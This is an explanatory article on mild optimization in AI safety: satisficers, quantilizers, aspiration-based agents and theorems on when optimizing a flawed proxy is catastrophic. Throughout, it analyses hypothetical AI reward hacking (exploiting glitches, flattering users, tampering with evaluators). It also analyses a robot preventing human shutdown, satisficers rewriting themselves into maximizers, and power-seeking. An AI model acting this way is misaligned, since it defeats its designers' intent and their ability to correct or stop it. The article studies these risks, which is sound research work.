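# Mild optimization: designing AI systems that optimize only moderately hard

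## What mild optimization asks for, and why

Mild optimization, sometimes called soft optimization, is the open problem in AI safety of building a system that achieves its goal well enough without searching for extreme ways to score higher. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a 2016 research agenda by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, introduces the problem with an advanced system instructed to make paperclips. The system uses every resource and trick it has to make as many as physics allows. If the operator asks for only 1,000, the system makes them, then still spends everything it can reach on making sure that there really are 1,000 and that its sensors had no faults. A penalty for side effects doesn't obviously help, because the system may put the same total effort into keeping bystanders from noticing it.

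Even the order for 1,000 paperclips, a small and finite goal, has no natural stopping point, because a system can always try to become more certain that it has filled the order. Jessica Taylor, the agenda's first author, gave a numerical example in a MIRI talk, *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*. A robot is meant to get a sandwich into a room. Walking over and making one works 99.9% of the time, but there is always a chance that a human will switch the robot off. A plan that also prevents such interventions might work 99.9999% of the time. A system that ranks plans by their probability of success picks the second plan, even though its goal was described correctly.

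Mild optimization, the seventh of the agenda's eight topics, aims for a system that uses enough resources to achieve its goal pretty well, with pretty high probability, through plans that are clever but not "maximally clever". Taylor, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch wrote the agenda at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley. *New paper*, MIRI's post announcing the agenda, places the topic under error tolerance, which is research on keeping a system safe even when its designers got the objective somewhat wrong.

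A maximizer is an agent that always picks the action with the highest expected score. The true objective is what a system's designers want, including everything they failed to write down. The objective they give the system is a proxy, because it only approximates the true one. Goodhart's law is the observation that optimizing a proxy hard tends to make it stop tracking the true objective. Reward hacking, or specification gaming, means scoring well on the proxy in a way that does badly on the true objective.

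A survey of large AI models, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), describes how this usually happens. Early in training, a high proxy score goes with real quality. Strong optimization then moves the model toward kinds of output that barely appeared in the evaluator's training data, where the score depends mostly on surface features. Padding answers, flattering users and tampering with the evaluator all exploit this gap between score and quality. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom the agenda quotes, gave a more general reason in 2014. If an objective depends on only some of the variables that a system can change, the best-scoring solution will often push the others to extreme values, and people may care about one of those variables.

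More capability makes this worse. Suppose programmers reward a learner for its score in a video game. A learner capable enough to find a scoring glitch will exploit it instead of playing the game, so it does worse at what the programmers wanted than a less capable learner would have.

### Where the agenda proposed to start

Taylor and colleagues began with a few existing ideas in machine learning that resembled mild optimization. Regularization, a penalty that discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely, can also produce less extreme behaviour. Early stopping ends training before the model fits its training data as closely as it could, because fitting it too closely makes the model do worse on new data. Makers of computer games limit how far ahead their programs search, since a chess program at full strength is no fun to play against. Their real goal, to challenge the player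 but not too much, is hard to specify, so they weaken the program instead.

None of this is a method. According to the agenda, many AI systems of the time were mild optimizers only because they lacked the resources and ability to be anything else, and this would become harder to rely on as systems improved. Such luck also fails the agenda's standard for a long-term solution, which can't depend on the system failing to come up with a particular strategy.

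To penalize a system for optimizing too hard, designers need to measure how hard it is optimizing, and nobody knew how to do that. Researchers had proposed measures of something like the capacity to optimize, such as Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's "universal intelligence", but apparently no one had tried to use one to limit optimization. It isn't clear that such a measure would work, because a very capable system may solve an easy task with almost no effort, which is behaviour a designer would want to keep.

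The agenda's first proposal is a penalty on displays of high intelligence, designed so that the system still reaches its goal quickly and wastes little, rather than simply becoming stupider. Another is a test bed of environments, such as classic Atari games, with glitches that some especially clever sequence of actions could exploit. Researchers could use it to look for designs that score well without exploiting the glitches. A third is to extend quantilizers, agents that pick at random from the best fraction of a trusted set of actions, to settings where that trusted set is hard to specify. The last proposal draws on the agenda's eighth topic, averting instrumental incentives, which are the reasons almost any goal gives a system to gather resources or resist correction. If a system had no tendency to modify itself or move its computation elsewhere, its operators could perhaps reduce its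 capabilities until it achieved only good-enough results, without worrying that it would acquire the missing capability for itself.

### Mildness is not low impact

MIRI distinguishes mild optimization, which limits the resources a system puts into a decision, from impact measures, which limit how much change the system decides to cause. The two are easy to confuse. Impact measures, the agenda's sixth topic, penalize a system for changing the world more than its task requires.

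Yudkowsky's example, in Arbital's *Mild optimization*, is an AI asked to paint one car pink. A mild optimizer paints the car and stops, while a low-impact maximizer also tries as hard as possible to drive its other effects toward zero, down to the twentieth decimal place. If the impact measure has even a subtle flaw, an AI optimizing that hard will tend to find it. The 2016 agenda describes such a flaw. Suppose a system is asked to build a house, and its impact is measured by comparing the world after it acts with the world had it done nothing. A family living in the house counts as change, so the system might lower its impact score by building the house and then keeping the family out.

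Mildness alone is not enough, because a system might find a plan that takes little effort and still turns galaxies into pink cars. Arbital therefore recommends combining mildness with low impact and a small, clearly achievable goal, so that the other parts put less optimization pressure on a flaw in any one of them.

### Does hard optimization of a flawed proxy end badly?

The case for mild optimization assumes that a maximizer with a slightly wrong objective does serious harm, which is not true of every wrong objective. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved that the outcome depends on how the errors in the proxy are distributed. If the distribution is long-tailed, so that enormous errors are rare but still likely enough to matter, pushing the proxy up can become useless for the true objective (the weak form of Goodhart's law) or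 harmful to it (the strong form). *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that the errors are independent of the true objective and adds a benign case, in which the correlation between the two measures falls to zero at high proxy scores but the expected value of the true objective keeps rising. The assumption of serious harm therefore needs an argument, and two theoretical papers from 2026 each offer one.

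*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) defines optimization in a way that covers many kinds of agent. An optimizer takes a target value function, a starting probability distribution over states of the world, and a number k for its optimizing power, and returns a new distribution. At k = 0 the distribution stays the same. Raising k never lowers the expected value of the target. As k grows without limit, nearly all the probability moves to states whose target value is close to the maximum, and the expected value approaches that maximum. The Boltzmann optimizer, for example, multiplies each state's starting probability by e^(k × value), then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one.

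A proxy is catastrophic if, for every starting distribution and every optimizer, optimizing it drives expected human value to its lowest possible level as k goes to infinity. How accurate must training be to exclude such proxies? In the simplest case, the world has N states, values run from 0 to 1, and training guarantees that the proxy differs from human values on at most a fraction β of the states.

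Theorem 4.1 covers the case where humans rate no state as perfect (a value of 1) and do not value all states equally. A catastrophic proxy then exists exactly when β is at least 1/N, which means the guarantee allows at least one wrong state. The proof uses a proxy that matches human values everywhere except at the worst state, which gets a 1. That state is the proxy's only maximum, so every optimizer ends up there. Theorem 4.2 allows for perfect states. If humans rate m states as perfect and use at least three different values, the threshold rises to (m + 1)/N. A catastrophic proxy then has to be wrong about all m perfect states as well as a terrible one, since otherwise some optimizer could end up at a perfect state.

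Cross and colleagues illustrate the one-error case with two trains approaching a junction where an agent controls two switches. If both trains turn, they crash.

| Setting of the switches | Human value | Proxy value |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The proxy is right about three out of four states, but a maximizer still crashes the trains. Twenty switches have over a million possible settings, and a proxy that is wrong about just one of them would be enough to cause a crash.

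The theorems concern the limit of unbounded power, so they don't show what happens before it, where mild optimization would operate. Running the Boltzmann optimizer on the railway table gives some idea. If all four settings start out equally likely, expected human value falls throughout, from 0.50 with no optimization to 0.26 at k = 10. If the crash instead starts out as a one-in-a-thousand event, with the other settings equally likely, expected human value rises from 0.67 with no optimization to 0.87 at k = 10, then falls to 0.62 at k = 50 and about 0.01 at k = 100. Moderate optimization of the same flawed proxy is therefore useful, provided the disaster was unlikely to begin with.

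A proxy counts as catastrophic only if it is bad under every optimizer. This requirement strengthens the existence results, because operators could not escape by choosing a different kind of optimizer. It also makes the more hopeful Theorem 4.2 weaker than it looks. Suppose a world has ten perfect states, and a proxy's only error is to rate the worst state as perfect too. By the definition this proxy is not catastrophic, since some optimizers would settle on one of the ten, even though others would choose the worst state. Cross concedes in *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, an informal account of the work, that many proxies are harmful under only some optimizers.

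A larger reservation is that the theorems prove catastrophic proxies exist but don't show how often training would produce one. In a continuous world, however strict the bound on disagreement, some catastrophic proxy satisfies it unless the bound requires perfect agreement. But the proof relies on adding a very thin spike of proxy value at the worst state, a construction that Cross and colleagues themselves call unnatural. Capping the largest disagreement at any state would exclude such spikes. If proxy and human values never differ by more than ε, the proxy's best state is at most 2ε worse than the true best, but nobody can check every state of the world to confirm that the cap holds.

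Their third model relies on what seems a far more ordinary mistake than a freak spike, which is giving the wrong relative weights to things people value. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, had found conditions under which leaving any attribute of value out of the proxy leads to arbitrarily large losses of value. In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), the philosopher Neth objected that a proxy may instead include every attribute but simplify how they combine. Cross and colleagues find that such a proxy can fail too. A restaurant agent that values both meals served and customer satisfaction, but weighs them differently from its owners, may end up serving as many meals as possible with no customer satisfaction.

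*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) makes the stronger claim that a capable enough agent tends to cause catastrophe, but it relies on stronger assumptions. In its model, a designer gives an agent a fixed proxy that scores only outcomes, not the actions that led to them. The agent knows its environment and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy score.

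Under one definition, a result is catastrophic if its value falls below a safety threshold set between two baselines. The first baseline is the value of the best policy chosen with no information about the environment or the true objective. A robot run by an untrained neural network, for example, falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The second is the value obtained by maximizing an objective unrelated to what people want, and it is assumed to be far lower than the first. A superintelligent robot maximizing such an objective would rearrange the world into something unrecognizable.

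Their first theorem bounds how much information about the true objective a proxy must carry to keep the agent above the threshold:

information needed, in bits ≥ (1/p) × D

Here p is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome. D is a KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution differs from another, and it grows roughly with the number of bits needed to specify one safe outcome. The factor 1/p appears because the designer does not know which outcomes will be attainable. If only one in a million is, the agent will have to go about a million places down the proxy's ranking to find it, so the ranking has to be right that far down. For a coding agent that maintains a company's software, an outcome is a whole future record of prompts, data and logs. The paper's guess is that specifying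 one such record takes terabytes, which must then be multiplied by millions or billions of records.

The theorem assumes that what people value is independent of what is attainable, and that the true values of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution. Under the second assumption, learning that one blackout is bad teaches the agent nothing about a nearly identical blackout. Another theorem relaxes this assumption by grouping outcomes into cells of equal value. For the coding agent, Marklund and colleagues argue that the bound stays enormous, assuming that the outcomes in a cell are either all attainable or all out of reach. Their argument depends heavily on that assumption, because a cell as broad as "the power grid ran all year and nobody disabled a safety check" would probably contain something attainable in almost any environment, and the factor of millions would then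 shrink toward one.

Goldilocks' law is the more useful result for mild optimization. It concerns an agent that, instead of simply maximizing a proxy score, trades that score against distance from the harmless, uninformed policies. However few bits the designer can supply, some proxy within that limit lets the agent do better than the harmless baseline at some nonzero level of optimization pressure. The only substantial condition is that some of the uninformed policies are better than others. This is also an existence result, so a given proxy may have no such level, and the guaranteed improvement may be tiny.

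It also doesn't tell a designer where the level lies. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that the point at which a proxy breaks cannot be located in advance, and conclude that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimization. But not knowing where the proxy breaks also makes it hard to know where to put the limit. In the railway example, the best k is about 16 when the crash starts out as a one-in-a-thousand event and zero when it starts out as one of four equally likely settings, although the proxy is the same in both cases.

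## Satisficing: accepting any plan above a threshold

Because the right amount of optimization is hard to find, a designer might instead decide beforehand what result is good enough and let the system stop there. The economist Herbert Simon named this strategy satisficing in the 1950s. Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, give two everyday examples. A foraging animal needs only enough energy to survive the night, and a person looking for an apartment stops at one that is good enough. The philosopher Nick Bostrom raised the possibility of using satisficing for AI in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

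The name covers two designs that people often confuse. One puts a cap on the utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how good it is, and then maximizes the expected value of the capped version. The other leaves the utility function alone and accepts any plan whose expected utility reaches a threshold. With a target of nine paperclips, and E standing for expected value, the two are:

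- capped utility: choose the plan with the highest E[min(paperclips, 9)]
- threshold rule: accept any plan with E[paperclips] ≥ 9

The threshold rule and the capped agent can lead to opposite choices. A commenter on Stuart Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) imagined a gamble with a 1 in 10^100 chance of producing 10^101 paperclips. Its expected yield is ten, so the threshold rule accepts it, while the capped agent would much prefer nine paperclips for certain. The word "satisficer" is best kept for the threshold rule, because the capped agent is an ordinary maximizer with an unusual utility function.

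That is also why the cap fails. As with the order for 1,000 paperclips, the agent can always try to become more certain. In Arbital's version, utility is 1 if there is at least one pink car and 0 otherwise, and the agent still prefers a success probability of 0.9999 to one of 0.999. Yudkowsky writes there that an agent will use up all the energy it can reach if, for every prospect, there is a slightly better one that takes one more erg (a tiny unit of energy). Capping utility doesn't remove this condition.

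### What the threshold leaves open

An agent that may carry out any plan with an expected utility of at least 0.95 has no reason to prefer 0.9999 to 0.96, so it can paint the car and stop. But it has no reason to avoid the more extreme plan either. The threshold rule only determines which plans are acceptable, so the agent's choice among them depends on how it searches or breaks ties. The first acceptable plan it finds might make 1,234,567 paperclips with 99.9% probability, to use the 2016 agenda's figures.

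The effect of satisficing also depends on where the threshold is. Shinriki and colleagues study bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among actions whose average rewards it doesn't know. If the threshold is halfway between the best average and the second best, only the best action passes, so satisficing is the same as maximizing. If no action can meet the threshold, the agent never settles on one. In their simulations, letting the agent adjust an unattainable threshold to the evidence reduced its losses. So a designer needs some idea of what is attainable to set a threshold that mild plans can meet.

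A low threshold has a drawback too, because it reduces performance. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) predicts that satisficing and similar limits would reduce performance too much to be worthwhile as a safety measure, because they restrict all of an agent's planning.

### Why a satisficer might build a maximizer

One plan that passes the threshold may be for the agent to build a maximizer or become one. Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, argued that this will often be the easiest plan. A maximizer always takes the best decision, while an otherwise identical agent that satisfices the same utility function sometimes takes a worse one. Expected utility is therefore at least as high with the maximizer, unless other agents punish it for being one. If a complicated strategy would reach the satisficer's threshold, the satisficer could also reach it by turning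 itself into a maximizer and leaving the strategy to the maximizer, which may be much less work for a system that can rewrite itself.

Sometimes a satisficer can meet its target only by becoming a maximizer. Another commenter described a satisficer, Sally, who wants an expected nine paperclips and appears on a game show. A coin toss decides whether she gets eight paperclips or goes on to a final round, where she can take nine or refuse them and get ten. As a satisficer she would take the nine, so before the toss she expects only (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5. If she first rewrites herself as a maximizer, she will refuse the nine, so she expects (8 + 10)/2 = 9, which meets her target.

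An agent that chose a whole strategy in advance wouldn't need to rewrite itself, since it would plan from the start to refuse the nine. Armstrong replied that such an agent already behaves like a maximizer. This is true in Sally's game, where only the best strategy meets the threshold. When several strategies meet it, the agent can still choose among them by whatever tie-breaking rule it had.

The word "want" in Armstrong's title is probably too strong. His argument shows that becoming a maximizer is acceptable to a satisficer whenever staying a satisficer is, but it gives the agent no reason to prefer becoming one. A satisficer with a simple, adequate plan may carry that plan out. The danger seems greatest when the threshold is hard to reach by direct means, which is also when people would most want a very capable system.

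Yudkowsky calls the missing property reflective stability. An agent is reflectively stable if it would not choose to build an agent of a different kind or replace itself with one. A satisficer is only reflectively consistent: it can approve of building another satisficer, but also of building a maximizer. Forbidding it to modify itself would not be enough. Without ever building a complete agent, it may set up many devices that, like a thermostat but more strongly, force part of the world toward one result. Within its own reasoning, taking the top-ranked option is often just as easy as taking a random good one. Arbital suggests that a mild optimizer should count the optimizing done by whatever it builds as its own, so that it could build another mild system but not a hard-optimizing one. Quantilizers are one attempt at a rule that doesn't treat building a maximizer as just another acceptable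 plan.

### Power-seeking without maximizing

A satisficer may tend to seek power even if it never builds a maximizer. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates this with Pac-Man. Suppose the game can end in three ways: a ghost kills Pac-Man at once, he survives and reaches a cherry, or he survives and reaches an apple. These endings have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order, which gives six possible utility functions. A satisficer with a threshold of 3 picks at random among the endings worth at least 3. Each row below represents two of the six utility functions.

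| Utility of dying | Utilities of the two fruits | Maximizer survives | Satisficer survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 and 5 | always | always |
| 5 | 10 and 0 | always | half the time |
| 10 | 5 and 0 | never | half the time |

The satisficer favours survival under two of the six utility functions and is evenly split under the other four. Averaged over all six, it survives two-thirds of the time, as does the maximizer. An agent that picked an ending at random would survive equally often, because two of the three endings require Pac-Man to be alive. The tendency to survive comes from the number of endings that require it, not from how hard the agent optimizes.

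The theorem requires the decision rule to be retargetable. A rule is retargetable from a small set of outcomes to a larger one if, whenever it favours the small set, swapping the utilities of some outcomes makes it favour the larger set. If n swaps do this, and no two of them ever produce the same utility function, then at least n times as many versions of any utility function make the rule favour the larger set as make it favour the smaller. In Pac-Man, n is 2. Turner and Tadepalli proved that when the larger set contains n copies of the smaller one, this holds for any rule that depends only on expected utilities. Such rules include satisficing, taking the best of a few randomly drawn options, and even minimizing utility. Staying active and gaining resources usually keep more outcomes within reach, so most versions of a goal lead such rules to favour them.

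The theorem is about choosing outcomes, but an agent also has to be able to bring them about. Turner and Tadepalli compare driving to a random destination with turning the steering wheel at random. They also use the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which far more screens lie outside the first room than inside it. DQN, an older learning algorithm, doesn't leave that room no matter which items earn it points, so its designers can't retarget it to the rest of the game. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will be more retargetable, so agents trained with them will tend to seek power.

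The theorem also doesn't show which goals training produces. Developers don't shuffle utilities at random, so counting all the possible shuffles tells us little about the one system they end up with. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad makes this objection to the 2021 theorem that Turner and Tadepalli generalized. He also shows that the result depends heavily on how a modeller divides up the outcomes. If the modeller replaces the single "shut down" state with a large network of harmless states, in which the agent only counts sheep, the same reasoning implies that most goals favour going there and staying. In Pac-Man, three distinguishable ways of dying would be enough to make most utility functions favour death.

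Thorstad's objection weakens the prediction about real systems, but it doesn't make the threshold any safer. Lowering the threshold of a rule based only on expected utility doesn't make the rule favor ordinary plans over extreme ones, so that preference has to come from somewhere else.

### Aiming for a range

The most developed constructive reply comes from SatisfIA, a project led by Jobst Heitzig at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research. *Aspiration-based designs 1. Informal introduction* proposes that an advanced AI should not maximize any function of the state of the world, and that programmers should write its decision algorithm by hand instead of letting it emerge from training. The AI's goals are aspirations, which are constraints on what it should achieve. The simplest aspiration, in *Aspiration-based designs 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm*, is to make the expected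 value of one variable equal a given number. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) extends this to ranges and to several variables at once.

Suppose an agent has to make between 4 and 6 paperclips in expectation. It first works backward from the end of the task to find the lowest and highest expected totals it can still reach from each situation and after each action. This involves computing a maximizing policy, mainly to find the top of the range.

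The agent then picks any action it likes as a candidate. If the totals within reach after that action include 4 to 6, it can simply go ahead. Say instead that they run from 7 to 10. The agent shifts its aspiration up until it fits, to 7–9, and looks for a second action to compensate. If that one allows totals from 0 to 4, the aspiration for it becomes 2–4. The agent takes the first action with probability 0.4 and the second with probability 0.6, which brings the average back to the original range:

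- lower end: 0.4 × 7 + 0.6 × 2 = 4
- upper end: 0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × 4 = 6

Suppose the agent takes the first action, which leads with equal probability to an unlucky situation (totals of 5 to 8 still possible) or a lucky one (9 to 12). The middle of its aspiration, 8, was a third of the way up from 7 to 10, so it centers its new aspiration a third of the way up whichever range it now faces. The new aspiration is 5–7 after bad luck and 9–11 after good luck, and these average to 7–9 as required. If an aspiration is too wide for the new range, the agent shrinks it. It then chooses its next action in the same way. After bad luck, the agent therefore settles for less instead of resorting to extreme measures to catch up.

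With several variables, the aspiration is a region instead of a range. A shopping agent might have to buy ten apples or oranges, in any mixture, for at most one euro each. It never combines the amount of fruit and the money spent into a single score. The region of attainable totals can have a complicated shape, so the algorithm works inside a simpler region. For two variables, this is a triangle whose corners are the results of three reference policies.

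Dima and colleagues proved that if the aspiration is attainable at the start, the expected totals will fall within it. The proof assumes a finite world in which no situation recurs and the agent knows every probability. It guarantees only the average. The paperclip agent above will often make too many or too few paperclips, which is one reason they suggest preferring actions that reduce the variance.

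Dima and colleagues had not proven a limit on how long the search for reference policies takes, so they tested it in random tree-shaped worlds with ten time steps and about a million possible endings. They ran 1,000 simulations for each number of variables d from 1 to 8, and the search needed fewer than 2d + 1 attempts on average. They also recorded a demonstration on a five-by-five grid, in which the agent finished with its aspiration still inside the original region. Neither test checked whether an agent with a flawed goal would avoid reward hacking.

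Many policies can meet the same aspiration, and some may be dangerous. Dima and colleagues consider random choice a useful safeguard because a random action is unlikely to be harmful in some special way. That is plausible for single actions, but less so for whole plans if many of the ways to reach the target involve gaining power. They therefore add safety criteria for choosing the candidate actions. One is "disordering potential", which measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future from a given situation if it malfunctioned or tried to. Another is the KL divergence between the agent's behaviour and a default policy, perhaps learned by watching people do similar tasks. The agent should choose actions with better safety scores more often, but not minimize these measures, since that would be hard optimization again. The designer still has to decide how strongly to favour safer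 actions and how to weigh the criteria against each other.

An upper limit helps a little with reflective stability, because a paperclip maximizer would overshoot a target of 4 to 6. But the agent could still build a machine that pursues the same target with enormous effort. According to the SatisfIA project, the agent might need a further rule against causing other agents to maximize, which is outside the project's scope.

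There seems to be no published test of the aspiration algorithm in a large environment, and Heitzig's later work instead gives the AI a quantity to increase. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026), that quantity is a long-term measure of people's power to achieve whatever goals they might have. Someone who can reliably attain any one of eight goals has three bits of power, since 2³ = 8, and the measure gives extra weight to people with the least power. The AI maximizes this measure "softly", choosing better actions more often but not always. A single parameter sets how strongly it prefers better actions, and an infinite value would make it a maximizer. An earlier paper on the same approach, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), keeps the parameter finite to avoid the risks of over-optimization. Soft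 maximization is hard to reconcile with SatisfIA's original rule against maximizing any function of the state of the world, and it makes the agent's mildness depend on one number that the designer has to get right.

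## Quantilizers: sampling from the best fraction of ordinary actions

A quantilizer gets its preference for ordinary plans from a base distribution, a trusted distribution that gives every action a probability. Jessica Taylor introduced the idea in a 2016 paper for AAAI's *AI, Ethics, and Society* workshop, at a large academic AI conference. The base distribution might, for example, weight each action by how likely a human is to take it. A q-quantilizer, where q is a number between 0 and 1, then chooses in three steps:

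1. Rank all actions by their expected proxy score.
2. Go down the ranking from the top until the actions on the list have a total base probability of q. If the last action would push the total past q, count only the part that fits.
3. Pick one action from the list at random, in proportion to the base probabilities.

A 0.1-quantilizer takes a random action from the top 10%. With q = 1 the agent imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximizer, but only over actions to which the base distribution gives some probability. A designer can approximate the rule by drawing many actions from the base distribution, scoring them all, and choosing at random among the best. This takes a lot of computation when q is very small. At q = one in a million, the agent would have to score millions of actions to find a few that qualify.

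Step 3 also fixes how the agent chooses among the acceptable actions, which a satisficer's threshold leaves open.

### The guarantee

Step 3 multiplies the base probability of each action on the list by 1/q and gives every other action a probability of zero. So no action ends up with more than 1/q times its base probability. Now let each action have a hidden cost, which can be anything the designers left out of the proxy as long as it is never negative. Multiplying each action's probability by its cost and adding up gives:

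expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of the base distribution

The designer doesn't need to know what the harm is or which actions cause it. Suppose there are 100 equally likely actions with proxy scores from 1 to 100, and the top-scoring one causes 1,000 units of hidden harm.

| Rule | Expected proxy score | Expected hidden cost |
|---|---|---|
| Base distribution | 50.5 | 10 |
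| 0.1-quantilizer | 95.5 | 100 |
| Maximizer | 100 | 1,000 |

This is the worst case for the quantilizer. If the costly action were ranked fiftieth, the 0.1-quantilizer would never take it.

No rule with the same guarantee can have a higher expected score than the q-quantilizer. Suppose a rule keeps its expected cost within 1/q times the base level for every possible cost function. One such function assigns a cost of 1 to one action and 0 to the rest, so its expected cost is the probability of that action. The rule therefore can't give any action more than 1/q times its base probability. The q-quantilizer gets the highest expected score possible under these caps because it gives the best action as much probability as its cap allows, then the second best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

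The guarantee limits the damage but doesn't ensure an improvement over plain imitation. If score and cost are in the same units, the 0.1-quantilizer in the table nets 95.5 − 100 = −4.5, while plain imitation nets 40.5. The best choice here would be q = 0.45, which nets about 55.8. If the hidden cost were 100 instead of 1,000, the 0.1-quantilizer would net 85.5 and imitation 49.5. So the right q depends on the hidden cost, which the designer doesn't know. The designer will also always be tempted to lower q a little, because only the gain in score is visible, not the added risk.

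Quantilization partly addresses the problem of reflective stability. Building a maximizer may well rank near the top of a quantilizer's options, but a 0.01-quantilizer is at most 100 times as likely to take any action as the base distribution is. If a human would build a maximizer with a probability of one in a billion, the quantilizer does so with a probability of at most one in ten million. MIRI sums this up by saying that maximizing can be a good way to satisfice without being a good way to quantilize. The same limit applies to seizing resources, or to lowering cancer rates by spreading some other fatal disease. It protects people only if such actions are rare in the base distribution, and building a maximizer might be fairly common in a distribution based on the behaviour of AI engineers.

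### Many decisions in a row

The guarantee covers a single choice, and it can weaken quickly when an agent quantilizes repeatedly. Taylor's example has two games. In each, the player names a number between 0 and 1 and wins that amount, and the base distribution is uniform. An agent with q = 1/8 that quantilizes each game separately names two numbers of at least 0.875. But if it quantilizes the pair as one decision, it picks at random among the pairs that add up to at least 1.5.

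Suppose all the hidden cost comes from pairs in which both numbers are at least 0.875. The base distribution produces such a pair once in 64 tries. The agent that quantilizes separately produces one every time, so its expected cost is 64 times the base level, compared with 8 times for the agent that treats the pair as one decision. With ten decisions at q = 0.1, the factor for separate quantilizing could reach ten billion.

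Treating a whole sequence as one decision restores the guarantee, but the agent gains little over the base distribution. Over 100 games of this kind, the top tenth of possible sequences averages about 0.55 per game, compared with 0.5 for the base distribution. Quantilizing each game separately at q = 0.1 would average 0.95.

A designer could assume instead that the total cost is the sum of separate costs for each decision. Quantilizing each decision separately is then safe again, because each cost grows by at most a factor of 1/q, and so does their sum. Taylor's stock-trading case shows how this assumption can fail. Every minute an AI buys or sells one share, and the base distribution is a coin toss. Another computer records a 0 for each purchase and a 1 for each sale, and after a million minutes it runs the record as a program. If the AI sold only in the minutes that match the 1s in a hostile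 AI's source code, it would launch that AI. Each trade has a base probability of one half, so under the additive assumption this sequence is at most twice as costly as random trading. But random trading would produce the sequence with a probability of only 1 in 2^1,000,000. An agent that quantilized each trade separately wouldn't produce it. The case shows only that nearly all of the cost can depend on the combination of choices.

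Quantilal control is a version of quantilizing built for long tasks. It describes the task as a set of states, with known probabilities of moving between them, and attaches an unknown penalty to each state. The designer supplies a reference policy, which takes the place of the base distribution, and assumes that its expected penalty is at most 1. The agent then chooses the policy with the best guaranteed result, which is the one that maximizes:

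expected reward − η × (largest ratio of time spent in any state to the reference policy's time there)

The number η sets how much weight the agent gives the unknown penalty, and later time steps count for less than earlier ones. The ratio plays the same role as 1/q. In the worst case, the whole penalty falls on the state that the agent visits most often relative to the reference policy, just as the optimality proof puts the whole cost on one action. Kosoy (2018) proved in *Computing an exact quantilal policy* that an algorithm can find an exact solution in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size, so quantilizing is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization.

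This helps with the stock-trading case only if the states include the file's contents. A state where the computer is about to run a hostile program would then have its own penalty, and the reference policy would almost never reach it. But a file of a million bits has 2^1,000,000 possible contents, so an algorithm whose work grows with the number of states would be useless. Kosoy's method also assumes that the agent already knows how its environment works.

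### What makes a base distribution safe

Human behaviour is the obvious source for a base distribution, but it isn't clear how to derive a distribution from it. A very good predictor of a particular person would often assign nearly all its probability to one action, which leaves a quantilizer almost nothing to choose from. A worse predictor would give a wider distribution, but the extra width would mostly reflect its own errors. One possible solution is to vary the circumstances slightly and see how the predicted choice changes. For example, the prediction could be repeated with the options in a different order, with the room a little colder, or with the person having just thought of some random word. This seems workable in most cases, although room temperature is a bad thing to vary if the person is deciding whether to wear a jacket.

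Learning the base distribution from human examples creates another problem. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that in an unfamiliar situation, a careful learner can't rule out actions the humans would never take, so it has to give them some probability. Their theorems concern a different way of limiting drift from a base distribution, but the problem seems to apply to quantilizers too. If the learner gives a probability of 1 in 1,000 to an action the humans would never take, a 0.01-quantilizer may take it one time in ten.

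A uniform base distribution over everything the agent could do is not a safe default either, because Turner and Tadepalli's power-seeking theorem also covers quantilizers that use one.

Even a perfect copy of human behaviour may be too risky to sample from, because the guarantee only limits a quantilizer's risk to a multiple of the risk in that behaviour. If ordinary actions lead to disaster one time in 1,000, a 0.01-quantilizer could still cause disaster up to one time in ten. Taylor also worried that, through butterfly effects, most ordinary actions might turn out either very well or very badly in the long run. People may accept that gamble because the good and bad outcomes roughly cancel out, but a quantilizer might keep the harm and lose the benefit.

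Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, made this worry precise. He splits performance into a stated reward, which is the proxy, and an unstated reward, which is everything else the designer cares about. The base distribution consists of human demonstrations, and its average unstated reward is no worse than −k. If the unstated reward of an action can never exceed c, then:

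expected performance ≥ expected stated reward − k/q − c × (1 − q)/q

When c = 0, the unstated part can only do harm, which gives Taylor's original guarantee. The guarantee weakens as c grows, and if c has no upper limit, there is no guarantee. Suppose half of all actions have an unstated reward of +1,000 and the other half −1,000. The demonstrations average zero and look harmless. But if the harmful half scores better on the proxy, a 0.5-quantilizer will choose only harmful actions and average −1,000.

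Carey proved that if the unstated reward has no upper or lower limit, only pure imitation has any guarantee. If it has a lower limit but no upper one, the best guarantee comes from either pure imitation or pure maximization rather than quantilizing. An upper limit is easy to believe in for a pinball game but much harder to defend for a system whose actions could affect the whole future, which is where people would most like a guarantee.

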